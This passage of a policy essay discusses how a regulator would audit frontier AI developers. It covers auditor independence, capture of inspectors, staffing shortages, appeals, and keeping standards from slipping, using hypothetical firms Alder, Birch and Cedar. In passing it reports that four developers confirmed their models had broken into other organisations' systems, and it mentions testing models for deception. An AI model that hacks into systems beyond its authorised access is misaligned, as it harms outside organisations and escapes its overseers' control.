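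A developer might leave an incident unreported to avoid the review, so developers that report promptly would need protection here too. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and the regulator could keep the review short for a developer that reported promptly.

Companies also need a way to challenge mistakes. They should see a draft of the findings, correct factual errors and have their objections recorded. If they still disagree, an independent arbitrator can decide. The extra audits should continue during an appeal, because Birch could otherwise delay them until after its next release. Harsher measures should reach a court sooner. ARI would let officials halt a developer's work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

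### Auditors the company does not choose

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. The Illinois law, for example, requires each large developer to retain a third party for its yearly audit. The problem affects voluntary evaluations too. Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

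Finance offers some discouraging examples. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the safety of packages of loans, and a bank that expected a poor rating could go to a more generous agency. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market in AI audits would similarly reward speed and low cost. Punishment after a failure may be too weak to prevent this. For example, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

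ARI proposes that if private auditors eventually took over most examinations from government staff, each developer would have two auditors for each kind of risk, one it picked and one the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The regulator would pay the auditors from a fund that developers pay into, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its income from one developer. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such payment schemes work.

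Independent auditors still depend on staff who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, employees who hear about the dismissals may tell the next evaluator less. A law could list what staff may show an auditor without permission, so that staff and employers both know the limits.

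### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in early 2026. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Demand has since grown quickly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

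Suppose a level 2 audit takes five people three months, and each of ten developers releases a major model every 110 days. Auditing every release would occupy a little over 40 people full-time, which the field could probably manage. Permanent teams need many more. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Teams of that size would take 150 to 200 people at all ten developers, a large part of the profession, but only 30 to 40 at the two worst.

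The shortage of auditors is therefore a good reason to vary the checks, but it could also make the scheme unworkable. Between July and September 2026, four developers confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If each had needed a permanent team at once, the regulator would have had to find 60 to 80 people in about two months. It could keep some staff in reserve. They would have little to do in a quiet year, but they could repeat other auditors' work to check whether two teams reach the same conclusion.

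More people will not solve every problem, because the methods are also immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on what outside assessments should cover or how to act on the results. If a law requires more audits than the field can do well, auditors will have a reason to do quick, shallow ones.

### When auditors get too close

An inspector who spends years inside one company may start to see its problems the way its managers do, or hope for a job there. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* calls the first cultural capture and the second material capture, and argues that both get worse when inspectors have a lot of discretion. The combination would place the largest inspection teams at the companies with the worst records, so the risk may be greatest at Birch.

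Discretion can also favour companies that are pleasant to deal with. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, sees it as an advantage that firms can earn lighter oversight by sharing information and responding to concerns. Birch could exploit this by answering emails quickly and giving good presentations. A published schedule limits this risk, because Birch still has to complete two releases properly before the extra team leaves.

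Rotating inspectors helps too, but each replacement has to learn how the company works. Replacing a third of the team each year might be a reasonable balance. Inspectors could also be required to wait before joining a developer they had examined. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But a long wait would make it harder to recruit people as inspectors when AI companies are eager to hire them.

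### How lighter checks can become lower standards

Suppose Alder and Birch must both test for hacking, but auditors repeat Birch's test after every release and Alder's only once a year. Between visits, Alder's managers start to accept a shorter test, and the auditors accept a written assurance that it was good enough. The legal minimum hasn't changed, but Alder is now held to a lower one in practice. Something similar could happen if the regulator kept extending Cedar's deadlines.

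The standard could also rise unfairly at Birch. An auditor who spends all year there will think of extra tests, and Birch may feel unable to refuse them. If a test is worth requiring, the regulator should add it to the minimum for every developer with a comparable model. ARI would let only the government decide whether the minimum is adequate, even if private auditors eventually did most of the checking. It would also forbid the regulator from lowering the margin of safety from one cycle of standards to the next.

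That rule protects the written minimum, but auditors could still apply the minimum unevenly. To check for this, government testers could give every comparable model the same secret test, with the same pass mark, before release. If Alder's models began to fail more often than Birch's, Alder would need closer checks, whatever its reputation.
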